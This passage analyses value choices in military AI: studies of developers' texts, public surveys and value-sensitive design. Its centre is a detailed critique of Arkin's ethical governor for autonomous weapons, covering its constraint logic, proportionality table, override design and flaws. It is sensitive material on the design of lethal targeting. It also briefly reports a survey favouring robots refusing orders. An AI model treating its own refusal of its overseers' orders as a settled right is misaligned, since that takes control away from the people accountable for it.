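Accidents reveal only the choices that went badly wrong, but researchers can also look for values in what developers write about their work. In *Dual-Use and Trustworthy?*, Schmid, Riebe and Reuter (2022) examined 13 documents, including web pages, flyers and scientific articles, from the Fraunhofer IOSB, a German research institute with both military and civilian customers. They drew up a list of values, partly from the European Union's 2019 guidelines on trustworthy AI, and counted the word stems that represented each one.

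| Words for | Military texts | Civilian texts |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 50 | 25 |
| Robustness | 13 | 1 |
| Safety and security | 32 | 29 |
| Explainability | 7 | 76 |
| Assistance to humans | 76 | 601 |

The elevenfold gap in words for explainability probably overstates how much more civilian developers care about explaining their systems. The counts are raw totals, not rates per thousand words, and a longer set of texts will contain more of almost everything. The totals across all 25 categories are 1,069 for the military texts and 2,132 for the civilian ones, which suggests that the civilian set is longer. Words for explainability make up 0.7% of the military total and 3.6% of the civilian total. Measured this way, the gap is about fivefold, and the gap for assistance to humans falls from eightfold to fourfold.

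Comparing two values within the same set of texts avoids the problem of length. In the military texts, words for accuracy outnumber words for explainability by about seven to one, while in the civilian texts words for explainability are more common, by about three to one. So these two small sets of documents do differ in emphasis.

The meaning of this difference is less clear. A paper about a device that assists surgeons will often use the word "assist", whatever its authors value. Schmid and colleagues also count "expressiveness" as a word for explainability, but in the passage they quote, it describes an advantage of a method for planning a vehicle's path. That passage comes from a document they treat as civilian there and as military elsewhere in the article. With only 13 documents, one misplaced text could change the totals considerably, and they say the selection is not representative.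 Even a perfect count would show only what developers tell their readers, and a team that often writes about accuracy could still choose a careless threshold.

They also observed, without relying on counts, that the institute's scientific articles openly discussed the problems of its methods, while its flyers and web pages presented the technology as relatively flawless. An official who relies on such a flyer when buying a system will miss the problems that the engineers described in the articles.

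The same study examined 2,438 citations in European patents for signs of ideas passing between civilian AI and weapons. It found no citations between the patent classes for AI and for weapons. This is weak evidence that such transfers are rare, because companies can keep software secret instead of patenting it, and governments can classify military patents.

### Designing with values in mind

If engineers can't avoid value choices, they could at least make them deliberately. The best-known method is value-sensitive design, which the computer scientist Batya Friedman and the psychologist Peter Kahn began developing in the 1990s. Boshuijzen-van Burken (2023) proposes using it for autonomous weapons. The method combines three kinds of work, and designers move back and forth between them.

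In the conceptual work, designers decide which values are at stake, whose values count and what to do when they conflict. They list the direct stakeholders, who will use the system, and the indirect stakeholders, who will be affected by it without using it. For the drone over the town, the officer is a direct stakeholder, while the patrols on the road, the village guards and the family in the house are indirect stakeholders. Boshuijzen-van Burken notes that designers often ignore the indirect stakeholders.

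In the empirical work, designers study these people through interviews, observation and measurement. They could watch officers use a trial version of the screen to see whether anyone reads the caveats. They could also ask people who know the district what farmers carry home at dusk, and how residents weigh the danger from the drone against the danger from the fighters.

In the technical work, the team finds out how the existing design supports or obstructs the values, then changes it. They might add an "unsure" class or photograph several hundred hoes and spades for the training data. If the officer then gets more "unsure" cases than she can handle, the team has to return to the conceptual question of how much delay the patrols should accept.

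Boshuijzen-van Burken's example of safety catches on guns shows why it matters whose values the designers have in mind. Some rifles have a separate lever that the soldier must move before firing. Some pistols have a catch built into the trigger, which prevents accidental shots without slowing the user down. Both designs serve safety, but the built-in catch removes a short delay before firing, which may make the gun less safe for the person it is pointed at.

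The method helps designers notice such conflicts, but not decide whose values should prevail. Boshuijzen-van Burken also assumes that using weapons is not wrong in itself if they serve justice and the state stays within the law. This is reasonable for an army that has decided to buy a drone, but it leaves less room for the view of campaigners at Article 36 that no autonomous system should target people.

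### What Australians designed on a budget

*Autonomous military systems beyond human control* (Boshuijzen-van Burken, de Vries and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2023 study in which 1,980 Australians chose improvements to two systems, a submarine that clears mines and a drone that drops bombs. The budget covered only about a quarter of the options, so participants had to give some up, which surveys about support for autonomous weapons usually don't require. Participants also explained their choices in writing.

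Before the design tasks, participants said what they thought of technologies that can detect and strike a target with little or no human intervention. Of the participants, 54% supported these technologies, 33% opposed them, and 13% did not know. The 33% included 25% who opposed the technologies unless they were better than humans at detecting and striking targets, and 8% who opposed them even then.

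The submarine could already detonate a mine on its own when it was 99% certain. About 31% of participants left it fully autonomous, 61% required it to get permission when it was less than 99% certain, and 7% required permission every time. Several participants explained that a mistake deep underwater would put few people at risk.

For the drone, which in the scenario hit its intended target in 98% of cases, participants chose from seven features.

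| Feature | Share choosing it |
|---|---|
| Video recordings of bombings | 40% |
| Emergency communication system | 39% |
| Extra battery power | 32% |
| Human-assisted decision making | 28% |
| Geographical restriction | 26% |
| Clasp for spreading seeds | 18% |
| Swarm mode | 10% |

Human control, at 28%, was about as popular as the typical feature, though less popular than video. Participants bought just under two features each, and the average feature also got about 28%, so the figure doesn't show that they rejected human control.

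Participants who had said they opposed autonomous systems differed in their design choices. The researchers used a statistical method to sort participants into three groups with similar choices. In the largest group, with 58% of participants, nobody chose human-assisted decision making, yet 30% had earlier opposed autonomous systems. Given the group sizes, about half of all opponents were in this group. If the opponents in the other two groups chose as their groups did, roughly a third of all opponents chose human control for the drone, only slightly more than the 28% of all participants who did.

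People may overstate how much they care about human control when they don't have to give anything up for it, but other explanations also fit. Most of the opponents had objected only to machines that were no better than people, and a drone with 98% accuracy may have satisfied them. Others may have thought that a battery failure over a town was the more pressing danger. The seven features did not include an option not to build the drone, so the 8% who rejected the technology outright could not express that view in their design.

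Experts had also chosen the features and helped to set the prices. If human control had cost half as much, more people would probably have bought it. An army that considers human control a legal requirement would not offer it as a priced option. The study received funding from the Australian government through a defence research centre, which is a reason to look closely at the features and prices but not to dismiss the answers.

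The written explanations are perhaps the most useful part for designers. The researchers included video recordings mainly to represent accountability, but many participants wanted them to improve the drone or check what it had hit. A designer who saw only the 40% figure might have built a sealed archive for investigators, when many of these participants wanted recordings for engineers to study after each mission.

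### Feedback after delivery

Choices made openly at the start can go out of date, as the choices built into Patriot did when its surroundings changed. The AutoPractices Project's *Governing AI Technologies in Military Systems from the Bottom Up* (2025) therefore recommends that users and developers keep exchanging information after an army begins using a system. The project, based at the University of Southern Denmark, used open-ended questionnaires, interviews and workshops to collect views from 47 specialists, including lawyers, current and former soldiers, engineers, academics and members of campaign groups.

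Among other things, participants wanted users to help design the screen and to be able to report errors without fear. One participant suggested a contract clause about "concept drift", when the world changes so that a system's training no longer fits it. The clause would let the army demand modifications at no extra cost if drift reduced meaningful human control. Without it, the army may have to keep paying a supplier for a system that no longer works as designed.

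The final version, the AutoPractices Project's *Strengthening Human Agency in the Military Domain* (2026), adds questions for the development stage, including who selects and who labels the training data. It also warns buyers not to let a supplier's priorities replace their own earlier objectives.

These recommendations come from experienced people, but the project did not measure whether armies that follow them make fewer mistakes. It also assumed that human agency should be strengthened, so the answers are not evidence that it should. Hawley's history of Patriot does independently support the advice on feedback. Testers had found the misclassifications, but the operators who needed to know about them never heard.

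### What openness would change

When designers disclose a value choice, the people who bear the risk can sometimes protect themselves, even if nobody changes the design. If the US Army had told its allies in 2003 that Patriot might mistake a descending jet without working IFF for a missile, British planners could have routed returning aircraft away from the batteries and required a check of each aircraft's IFF after take-off. The head of the Royal Air Force's Strike Command recommended such a check after the accident.

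People in the town have fewer ways to do this. A farmer who learns that the drone tends to mistake hoes for rifles could leave his hoe in the field, but the army can't easily warn him without also telling the fighters. Boshuijzen-van Burken names secrecy as one of the main obstacles to value-sensitive design for weapons. An army can still show its thresholds and error rates confidentially to inspectors, allies or a parliamentary committee. That would reveal who chose the numbers and give someone a chance to object.

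A ratio of nine to one may still be wrong after an official has openly approved it. If the reports about Lavender are accurate, the officers could see the cut-off but moved it anyway. Openness can restrain a unit only if someone outside it is able to refuse a change.

It also matters who takes part in the choice. The Australian sample was broadly representative of the country that would own the drone. The AutoPractices specialists came from every inhabited continent, but the project selected them for their expertise. People who live in a target area are clearly indirect stakeholders, but neither project set out to consult them as a group.

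There are practical reasons for this. Engineers usually start work years before anyone knows which town the weapon will be used over. Once a war has begun, residents may be unreachable or afraid to speak, and some will support the other side. Residents will also disagree. For example, a shopkeeper whom the fighters extort may accept more risk from the drone than a farmer whose fields lie beside the road.

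Designers could still talk to refugees, aid workers and people who have lived under drones in earlier wars. These people would know things that the developers of the invented drone did not, such as which households keep rifles and where families sleep in summer. They could also say what risk they would accept, and for what purpose. An army could then no longer claim that the farmers had no view, though it might still overrule them.

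## How does an ethical governor turn the laws of war into code?

Engineers who want a weapon to follow the law must add legal rules to software that already contains other people's choices about classes, labels and thresholds. The best-documented early attempt is the ethical governor that Ronald Arkin, Patrick Ulam and Brittany Duncan programmed at the Georgia Institute of Technology in 2009. Arkin believed machines could eventually behave better than soldiers, and according to *Ethical Robots* in Communications of the ACM, the US Army gave him a three-year, $300,000 grant to work on the idea. The prototype controlled only a simulated drone, but the team published its algorithm, figures and two worked scenarios, so outsiders can follow a decision from beginning to end.

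### A gate in front of the weapon

The name comes from the governor on James Watt's steam engine, which kept the engine's speed within safe bounds. Arkin placed his governor between the software that proposes actions and the hardware that carries them out. In the demonstrations, the proposing software had a crude default of attacking every enemy target the drone identified. The team chose this default to show the governor at work, and expected a real weapon to have ethical limits in the proposing software as well.

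Arkin, Ulam and Wagner, in *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*, a later account of the same design, state the basic requirement in the notation of sets. Let ρ be a response by the robot, and let U be the set of all unethical lethal responses. Then:

**for every response ρ that the robot carries out, ρ ∉ U**

The robot may not take any action in U, the set of unethical lethal actions. If a proposed response is in U, the governor replaces it with the "null response" (doing nothing) or an acceptable alternative. It also tells the operator and the robot's planning software which constraint blocked the response.

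Doing nothing always satisfies this requirement, because U contains only lethal acts by the robot. A drone that watched a truck bomb drive into a clinic and did nothing would comply. No computer holds a list of every unethical action, so the governor has to use its stored rules and its information about the scene to work out whether an action is in U. The software can therefore guarantee only that the robot takes no action those rules forbid, and only if that information is correct.

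### Turning a scene into statements

The governor can't apply rules directly to video, so a component called the evidence generator first converts sensor readings, maps and mission data into statements that are either true or false, such as "the target is within the kill zone" (the area where the drone's orders allow it to fire). It puts these statements in a shared store called the blackboard and recomputes them each time a new proposal arrives.

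The drone's perception software gives each target a class, such as combatant, and a level of certainty. Before the mission, someone sets a certainty threshold for each class. A target that reaches the threshold counts as "sufficiently discriminated". The drone may not attack one that falls short, though it may manoeuvre for a better look. If the threshold is 0.90, targets with certainties of 0.91 and 0.999 both count as sufficiently discriminated, and the later rules don't use the difference.

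Small doubts can also add up. Suppose an attack depends on four statements, each 95% likely to be right, and the errors are independent. The chance that all four are right is 0.95⁴, or about 81%. The team expected a probabilistic method to combine evidence from several sources, but left the choice of method for later.

Each coded constraint is a small record. It shows whether the rule is a prohibition or an obligation, whether it comes from the laws of war or the rules of engagement, and whether it is active on this mission. It also contains an English description for the operator and a "logical form" that the computer evaluates. The program does not check that the two agree.

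In the team's own example they don't quite agree. The English description prohibits attacks on cultural property, including buildings dedicated to religion, art and science. The logical form is:

**TargetDiscriminated AND TargetWithinProxOfCulturalLandmark**

The rule's English wording protects a museum, but its logical form also protects a tank parked beside one. This cautious translation prohibits some attacks that the law might allow. Someone also had to decide that a cemetery, which may have no buildings, counts as a cultural landmark.

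Other rules are harder to translate because lawyers dispute what they mean. Park's *Ronald C. Arkin*, a synopsis of Arkin's 2009 book, includes a comment by Sarah Knuckey, who points to a decade of heated debate over distinction and over which civilians are taking a direct part in hostilities. To encode a disputed rule, a programmer has to choose one reading of it.

### The order of the tests

The governor tests a proposed attack in a fixed order:

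1. The robot has authority to use lethal force, military necessity exists, and a person has accepted responsibility.
2. The target is sufficiently discriminated.
3. Every active prohibition is false.
4. At least one active obligation is true.
5. A component called the collateral damage estimator finds a way to attack whose expected harm is acceptable for this target.

The middle three tests fit on one line. If D means that the target is discriminated, F₁ to Fₘ are the prohibitions and O₁ to Oₙ are the obligations, the attack can proceed to the last test only if:

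**D and not (F₁ or … or Fₘ) and (O₁ or … or Oₙ)**

If a test fails, the program sends a suppression message to the "lethality permitter", a software gate just before the weapon, and the robot continues its mission. The outline has a separate branch for targets who have surrendered or been wounded, where the robot asks friendly forces to take them prisoner. This branch is sensible, but it depends on other software recognising the surrender.

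The fourth test is that the mission's orders must require the attack. Arkin, Wagner and Duncan (2009), in *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, insist on this even when nothing prohibits the attack. They argue that the requirement makes responsibility easier to trace, because a person has approved each obligation in advance.

If the staff leave out an obligation, the drone leaves a target alone, but if they leave out a prohibition, or nobody has marked the cemetery on the map, the drone may attack. The list of prohibitions therefore needs to be complete, and it is also the harder list to complete because it has to cover everything that could be wrong with an attack.

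The 2009 version of the published outline also lacks an instruction for cases in which every option would do too much harm. Its line that optimises proportionality leads directly to "engage target". The accompanying text and a separate routine did provide for blocking such an attack, and the later account by Arkin and colleagues adds the missing branch. The omission was probably harmless in a research prototype, but a lawyer who reviewed only the outline would have approved a weapon without the safeguard that the text described.

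### The funeral

The first scenario is loosely based on a real decision. In July 2006, American forces in southern Afghanistan photographed a group of Taliban insurgents, 190 by NBC's count, standing in rows in a cemetery. According to CBS News' *U.S. To Probe Leaked Photo Of Taliban*, the Americans considered bombing the group but decided against it.

In the simulation, the drone identifies a gathering of enemy troops at a funeral inside a kill zone, and the proposing software calls for an attack. The blackboard contains four relevant statements: the target is discriminated, it is in the kill zone, it is a gathering of troops, and it is near a cultural landmark. The governor checks these statements against the prohibitions.

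- "The target is outside the mission boundaries" is false.
- "The target is a civilian hospital" is false.
- "The target is discriminated and near a cultural landmark" is true.

If even one prohibition applies, the governor suppresses the attack without needing to check for obligations or estimate casualties. It then reports the reason to the commander.

The program and the officers both held fire, but they reached that decision in different ways. The American military said its people had watched the group for a significant period and concluded that it was in a cemetery, probably for the funeral of insurgents killed earlier that day. In the simulation, the cemetery was already on the map as a protected landmark. The rule that blocked the attack also makes no reference to funerals. If the same mourners had gathered in an open field inside the kill zone, this prohibition would not have applied.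 If they walked out of the cemetery to their cars, the governor could permit an attack at its next evaluation. The officers may also have kept that option open, since the military described its decision as applying to "that specific location and time".

It is also unclear whether the law required restraint. NBC attributed the decision to rules of engagement that barred attacks on cemeteries, and the military gave no reason. The prototype files its prohibition under the laws of war. This affects who can change it, because the prototype keeps rules of engagement in a short-term memory for each mission and the laws of war in a long-term memory with stricter protection. If the prohibition was really a general's policy, the programmers made it harder to change than it had been.

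### The convoy and the taxi

In the second scenario, the drone finds an enemy convoy with a hospital to the west, a heavily populated apartment building to the north and a taxi standing to the south. The drone carries four Hellfire missiles and two GBU-12 bombs. The team invented figures for using each weapon against a small convoy, including a chain gun that the drone didn't carry in this scenario.

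| Weapon | Chance of neutralising the convoy | Radius of harm to non-combatants | Radius of structural damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain gun | 2% | 1 ft | 0.5 ft |
| Hellfire missile | 20% | 20 ft | 10 ft |
| GBU-12 bomb | 90% | 2,000 ft | 500 ft |

This time none of the prohibitions is true, but one obligation, "Enemy convoys must be engaged," is. The collateral damage estimator therefore searches for an acceptable attack, starting with the GBU-12 and trying one release position after another.

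A release position that puts the hospital inside the circle of structural damage violates a prohibition, so the estimator rejects it however important the convoy is. The apartment building isn't on the list of protected places, but the estimator also rejects a position that would damage it, because the harm would be too great for a target of this importance. Eventually it finds a position that spares both buildings but may kill the people in the taxi. The governor accepts this position and permits the bomb's release.

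### How much harm a target is worth

The estimator uses a table to determine whether harm is acceptable. Every target has a military necessity level from 1 to 5, with 5 the highest.

| Military necessity | No collateral damage | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Permitted | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| 2 | Permitted | Permitted | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| 3 | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted | Forbidden |
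| 4 | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted | Forbidden |
| 5 | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted |

The team described these values as purely hypothetical, so it would be unfair to criticise them as a proposal for real wars. Moving a target from level 2 to level 3 changes medium harm from forbidden to permitted, even though the target, the bystanders and the coded laws of war stay the same. Moving it from level 3 to level 4 changes nothing. At level 5 the table sets no limit on harm, and only the prohibitions remain. A table with a fifth column for "extreme" harm, forbidden at every level, would have been just as easy to program.

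The columns need interpretation too, because somebody has to decide how many deaths count as "low". In the convoy scenario, the possible deaths in the taxi evidently counted as low. The team is inconsistent about the rows. It introduces both scenarios with a necessity of 2, which it calls relatively low, but later describes the necessity in the convoy scenario as moderate. The possible deaths in the taxi are acceptable at either 2 or 3, but damage to the apartment building might not be if someone classed it as medium.

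In an interview published by Weng (2017), *Technical challenges in machine ethics*, Arkin said that a human being assigns the military necessity. The governor therefore receives a number from a person and applies the consequences, rather than working out for itself what destroying a convoy is worth. The roboticist Noel Sharkey (2012), in *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare*, separates the "easy" proportionality problem of choosing the weapon and aim that do least damage from the "hard" one of deciding whether to use force at all. He noted that the American military already had software for the easy problem, known as bugsplat. The governor's estimator handles the easy problem, but people answer the hard one beforehand, when they fill in the table.

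Matthias (2011), in *Algorithmic moral control of war robots*, objects that the comparison with a steam engine's governor hides a conflict of interest. The owner of an engine wants the governor to work, since nobody gains when the engine runs too fast. But an officer who badly wants to destroy the convoy may gain from a looser governor, and if the same officer rates the convoy's importance, he or she can easily raise a 2 to a 3. An army could reduce this risk by having a different officer set the levels before the mission, but it would then be less able to respond to events.

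### The choice of weapon, and other numbers

The museum rule also needs a specific distance in place of "near", as the order about inhabited houses did. With a limit of 50 metres, the drone could attack men gathering just down the road from the cemetery. With a limit of 500 metres, each landmark would protect an area a hundred times as large, and a town with a few mosques and a museum might be almost entirely off limits. Residents would probably welcome that, but it could also give fighters a safe place to meet.

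A less visible choice is that the estimator starts with the most effective weapon and compares all its release positions. It moves to a less effective weapon only if the harm is too high for the target or every position violates a prohibition. In the convoy scenario, the GBU-12 passes, so the estimator never evaluates the missiles.

By the team's figures, one GBU-12 has a 90% chance of neutralising the convoy. If the drone fired all four Hellfires instead, and each had an independent 20% chance, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 1 − 0.8⁴, or about 59%. The radius of harm to non-combatants would fall from 2,000 feet to 20 around each missile, so each missile would endanger an area 10,000 times smaller. The people in the taxi would very probably live. Officers would disagree about whether to accept a 31-percentage-point lower chance of success for that, but the software doesn't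 present them with the choice.

This does not fit well with the principle the team said it was following. Michael Walzer, a philosopher of war, argued for "double intention", under which attackers must try to reduce civilian deaths, not simply accept them as a side effect. The estimator applies this requirement when it compares places to drop one bomb, but not when it chooses between the bomb and the missiles. A programmer could reverse the search, starting with the least harmful weapon and stopping at the first with an adequate chance of success, but someone would then have to define "adequate".

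The outline of this routine also appears to contain a mistake. After trying all the positions for a weapon, the routine compares the limit with the harm at the last position it tried, instead of the smallest harm it found. If the outline were followed literally, the routine could abandon a weapon that had an acceptable position, or approve one that had none. A programmer would probably notice the mistake, but a legal adviser asked to approve the logic might well miss it.

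Arkin's team made similar choices in a companion component, the ethical adaptor, which compares the damage after a strike with the estimate made before it. If the damage is worse than expected, the adaptor raises a variable called "guilt". As guilt rises, the robot loses access to its weapons, starting with the most destructive. In one simulated strike, a bomb unexpectedly kills two non-combatants and damages a civilian building. The deaths themselves add 2 points, the excess over the permitted casualties adds 50 and the excess damage to the building adds 25. The program multiplies the sum by 0.75 because the mission is of medium importance, which gives about 58 out of a maximum of 100. Arkin and colleagues call these numbers arbitrary placeholders. But by design, a mission's importance discounts civilian deaths twice, because the governor allows more harm on a more important mission and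 the adaptor then adds less guilt for the same deaths.

### Overriding the governor

In the design that Arkin and colleagues describe, stopping an attack is easier than forcing one. A single operator can stop an attack immediately from the console, without giving a reason. People can also overrule the governor when it forbids an attack, because it might block a justified one, but it would be little protection if anybody could do this. Forcing a forbidden attack therefore takes two people, ideally the operator and an immediate superior, who must send separate coded messages in the right order.

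Before the weapon fires, the system displays and explains each constraint that the attack would violate, and the operator has to tick off each one. It also reports the override to military lawyers and international authorities. The design relies partly on deterrence, since few officers would want lawyers to see which rules they were about to break. But Arkin and colleagues generally advise against this kind of override and suggest that it may be wise to leave it out, in which case the system could err only by holding fire. They kept the option open because Walzer accepts that leaders may have to break the rules of war when catastrophe is imminent, and they wanted to reserve that decision for people.

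*An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment* (Arkin, 2009) summarises a survey in which 59% of participants said that an autonomous robot should have the right to refuse an order it finds unethical. The typical participant was an American or western European man in his twenties or thirties with a lot of computer experience, so the figure is a poor guide to wider opinion.

In the published logic, an override reverses the governor's setting, turning "fire" into "don't fire" and "don't fire" into "fire". Logicians call this an exclusive or. It is dangerous if the governor's setting changes while an override is on. Suppose the governor permits an attack and the operator overrides it to stop the drone. A child then walks into view, and the governor changes its setting to "don't fire". If the override is still on, the combined result becomes "fire".

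The rule requiring two people would prevent this if the software recorded which kind of override the operator intended. A simpler solution is to use two separate switches and always give "stop" priority. Either would be easy to build, but the example shows that a design can state a sound principle in its text and still have logic that endangers someone.

A person who can't override the governor might try to change its rules, so the design also requires two keys to change the laws of war in long-term memory. Rules of engagement are easier to change because they differ between missions, but the operator must read and accept each obligation to use force before the mission begins. The necessity levels and the distance that counts as "near" affect who dies at least as much as these rules do, so the two-key requirement would protect little unless it also covered those numbers.

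### What the simulation shows

The prototype showed in 2009 that programmers could write some limits on force as logical statements, connect them to a simulated drone and get the results they intended. It contained a simple inference engine, the part of a program that draws conclusions from rules, to evaluate its constraints, although Sharkey wrote that it had none. Its explicit rules have an advantage over a neural network trained to approve or reject attacks, because an inspector can read them and the governor can display the rule responsible when it blocks an attack.

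The team's simulation skips the most difficult part of the problem by giving the drone correct information about who is an enemy and where the hospital is. Arkin and colleagues later acknowledged that accurate target identification was beyond the state of the art in most situations, though they believed machines would eventually surpass people at it. Sharkey fairly described the governor as a "back-end system" that depended on sensors others had yet to develop.

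The governor can't compensate for poor identification. In the earlier example, software flagged 140 people in a town, but only 45 were combatants. The governor would check the kill zone, the landmarks and the expected damage for all 140, but it would treat the other 95, who were farmers, as enemy fighters. It might save some of them by blocking strikes near a mosque, but it couldn't correct the misidentification.

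The scenarios are also few, and the people who wrote the rules chose them. Nobody compared the governor's answers with those of experienced officers or measured its error rate. In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, Arkin called these first steps "very preliminary and subject to major revision" and listed target identification and the translation of treaties into usable code among the remaining problems.

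Arkin also came to describe a narrow role for such weapons. In the interview with Weng, he said it was impossible to capture all the laws of war in code, and that designers should select the rules relevant to a particular task, such as clearing a building or countering snipers. He recommended the systems for high-intensity fighting between states and advised against them in counter-insurgency, which would rule out using the governor in the Afghan cemetery case.

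### What became of the design

In his final report to the Army in September 2009, Arkin said that all the project's goals were complete and described tests in the laboratory's simulator. He later told Weng that the project had ended around 2010 and that the team had never intended to field the system, though he hoped others might use its ideas. When Communications of the ACM asked whether the Pentagon would do so, he said that researchers hand in their work and get little or no feedback.

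None of these accounts names a weapon in service that uses the governor, but one could still exist, because armies rarely publish their targeting software. The think tank CNAS (2021) describes American munitions that can complete an attack on their own once a person has fired them. A weapon can do this without a component that tests each attack against coded law, so these munitions don't show whether the governor is in use.

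Arkin's laboratory reused the idea of an ethical governor in a robot for people with Parkinson's disease and their carers. The disease can stiffen a patient's face, and the relationship may suffer when the carer can no longer read the patient's expressions. The researchers based the new governor's rules on guides to occupational therapy, and it intervened if, for example, either person began to shout or walked out of the room. By 2017 the team was testing it with older volunteers who did not have the disease.

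In *Doctrine and Ethics Compliant Autonomy Using An Ontological Framework*, the military researchers Brutzman, Blais and colleagues extend the plans and constraints that the American military already uses for people into a form that both people and robots can read. *ASIMOV* describes a programme at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, that aims to produce benchmarks for how ethically difficult a military task is and how ready an autonomous system is to perform it. DARPA (2024) announced seven research contracts for the programme. Developers could use such benchmarks to test a governor, but the benchmarks wouldn't block an attack.

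Several designs from 2026 still place a layer of rules between a proposed action and the machine, but they handle exceptions and overrides differently. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026), which covers autonomous systems in general, gives a rule a default obligation and "hedge clauses" that specify when a different obligation replaces it. Arkin's prohibitions had no such clauses, so an exception required two people with keys. *Policy-Aware Edge LLM-RAG Framework for Internet of Battlefield Things Mission Orchestration* (2026) includes a rule for a simulated checkpoint that an operator's instructions cannot override the rules of engagement, the option Arkin and colleagues had thought might be wiser.

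*Law at the Speed of AI* (November 2026) proposes a "legal interlock" that would apply rules of engagement and the commander's intent before a system acts. For some classes of engagement, several officers would each have an interlock, and the system could use force only if all the interlocks allowed it. This design could therefore require several approvals even for an attack that the rules permit, while Arkin's required two people to release an attack that the rules forbade. The paper leaves the interlock's application to lethal autonomous weapons for a later paper.

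## Which legal rules can a machine compute, and which need an evaluation?

Some targeting rules are much easier to code than others because they differ widely in what it takes to apply them. Arkin's governor could calculate whether a target was near a cemetery, which requires a map, but a person had to tell it how important the convoy was. Deciding whether a convoy is important enough to justify killing the people in a taxi means comparing two things that the law doesn't measure on the same scale.

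### What a program needs as input

A program can apply some rules just by checking a place or an object. Suppose the no-strike list includes a town's clinic, and no missile may land within 200 metres of it. The program needs the coordinates of the target, the outline of the clinic, the possible error in each, and the distance by which the missile tends to miss. If the measured distance is 210 metres and the combined error could be 15, a program designed to be cautious holds fire, because the missile could land 195 metres from the clinic. This check is easy to compute, but it protects only the places on the list. The law also protects a clinic that a doctor opened in her living room last week, but the program won't account for it until somebody adds it to the list.

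Other rules require an interpretation of conduct, such as whether a civilian is taking a direct part in hostilities. In guidance published in 2009, the ICRC set three conditions: the act must be likely to cause a certain level of harm, cause that harm directly, and have the purpose of helping one side against the other. Suppose the drone finds a man digging beside the road at two in the morning. He may be burying a bomb, or he may be a farmer clearing a ditch because his turn for the irrigation water comes at night. A classifier could reliably detect that he is digging, but that would not show that he is attacking. The program would also need to detect what he puts in the hole and have evidence of his purpose, such as where he came from and whether farmers here often work at night. It would then need to detect when any participation ends, because he regains his protection at that point.

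To judge proportionality, a program would have to forecast civilian deaths, injuries and damage, forecast what the attack would achieve, and decide whether the harm is excessive in relation to the advantage. Engineers can check a forecast of blast damage against real craters, but they have no comparable way to check a judgement that harm was excessive.

Many rules require both computation and evaluation. Under Article 57(3) of Additional Protocol I, an attacker who can choose between several targets for a similar military advantage must choose the one that endangers civilians least. Software can estimate the danger to civilians around two bridges, but someone has to evaluate whether destroying one would bring a "similar" advantage to destroying the other.

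### Open texture

The British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart explained why even a carefully worded rule leaves some cases undecided. In his example, a rule that bans vehicles from a park clearly covers a car, but the meaning of "vehicle" doesn't settle whether it covers a bicycle, roller skates or a toy car, so someone has to decide based on the rule's purpose. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), Hart called this feature of rules "open texture". He thought rule-makers can't avoid it, because they can't foresee every combination of facts and haven't yet decided what they would want in cases they never imagined. If they fixed the meaning in advance, they would be deciding those cases blindly.

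A programmer has to fix the meaning of an open-textured term in advance. If "vehicle" is defined as "any wheeled object heavier than 50 kilograms", the program will classify every object, including ones nobody had in mind, such as a loaded pram. A programmer can therefore still code an open-textured rule, but the code will decide cases that the law left open, often without anyone having thought about them.

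Hart also believed that most cases are clear, since rules would otherwise be useless as guides, and this view favours automation. The American legal philosopher Lon Fuller doubted that words alone make the clear cases clear. He imagined local patriots who want to mount a working army truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck is a vehicle by any definition, but the ban on vehicles in the park was hardly aimed at it. A drone could face the same difficulty with an old tank on a plinth in a town square. Its software would probably give the tank a high score for "tank", although destroying it would achieve nothing. A programmer can add an exception for such monuments, but only after she has thought of the case.

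### One strike, two reasonable answers

Like "vehicle", the word "excessive" in the proportionality rule has an open texture, but applying it also requires comparing different kinds of things. Civilian harm consists of deaths, injuries and wrecked buildings, while military advantage consists of things like ground, time and destroyed equipment. No treaty specifies how much civilian harm a given military advantage can justify.

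International lawyers deal with this by asking what a reasonable military commander would have decided. In 2000, a committee reviewing NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia for the prosecutor of the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal proposed that standard for weighing military advantage against harm to civilians. It doubted that a human rights lawyer and an experienced combat commander would weigh them the same way, and expected that even commanders would sometimes disagree in close cases. In 2003 the tribunal's judges applied a similar test to Stanislav Galić, who had commanded forces besieging Sarajevo. They asked what a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position could have expected from the information available. The standard therefore allows for a range of acceptable answers, and it doesn't penalise a commander for facts that emerged later.

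Suppose a truck full of mortar shells is parked beside a bakery. Two officers agree that a strike would probably kill two civilians, stop the enemy's mortar fire for two days and prevent several casualties among their own soldiers at a nearby outpost. They also agree to score harm and advantage in points, with 10 points for each expected civilian death, and to call the harm excessive if it scores higher than the advantage. They disagree only about how much their own soldiers' safety counts as military advantage, which lawyers also dispute.

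| | First officer | Second officer |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harm to civilians | 20 | 20 |
| Two days without mortar fire | 12 | 12 |
| Safety of soldiers at the outpost | 12 | 3 |
| Total advantage | 24 | 15 |
| Harm divided by advantage | 0.83 | 1.33 |
| Result | Permitted | Forbidden |

The numbers are invented, but both positions are defensible. The first officer could argue that an army can't hold the outpost without living soldiers. The second could reply that soldiers accept risks that people queuing for bread do not. A tribunal might well find both decisions reasonable.

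A program needs one number for the soldiers' safety and will apply it at every outpost until someone changes it. This would make decisions more consistent, which has some value, since the same officer might score the same strike differently after a bad week. But it would also build in one answer to a question on which people can reasonably disagree. The limit matters just as much. The law forbids excessive harm, which isn't obviously the same as harm that outweighs the advantage. With a limit of 1.5, both officers would permit the strike.

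Armed forces sometimes set a numerical limit on civilian casualties as a matter of policy. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), a study of language models in military decisions, takes its thresholds for acceptable civilian harm from an American military concept called the Non-combatant Casualty Value. A casualty limit is easy to code, but it can't replace the legal rule because it ignores the target's military value. If the limit is three, a strike expected to kill two civilians passes whether the target is an ammunition truck or one fighter's motorcycle.

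### The hospital exception

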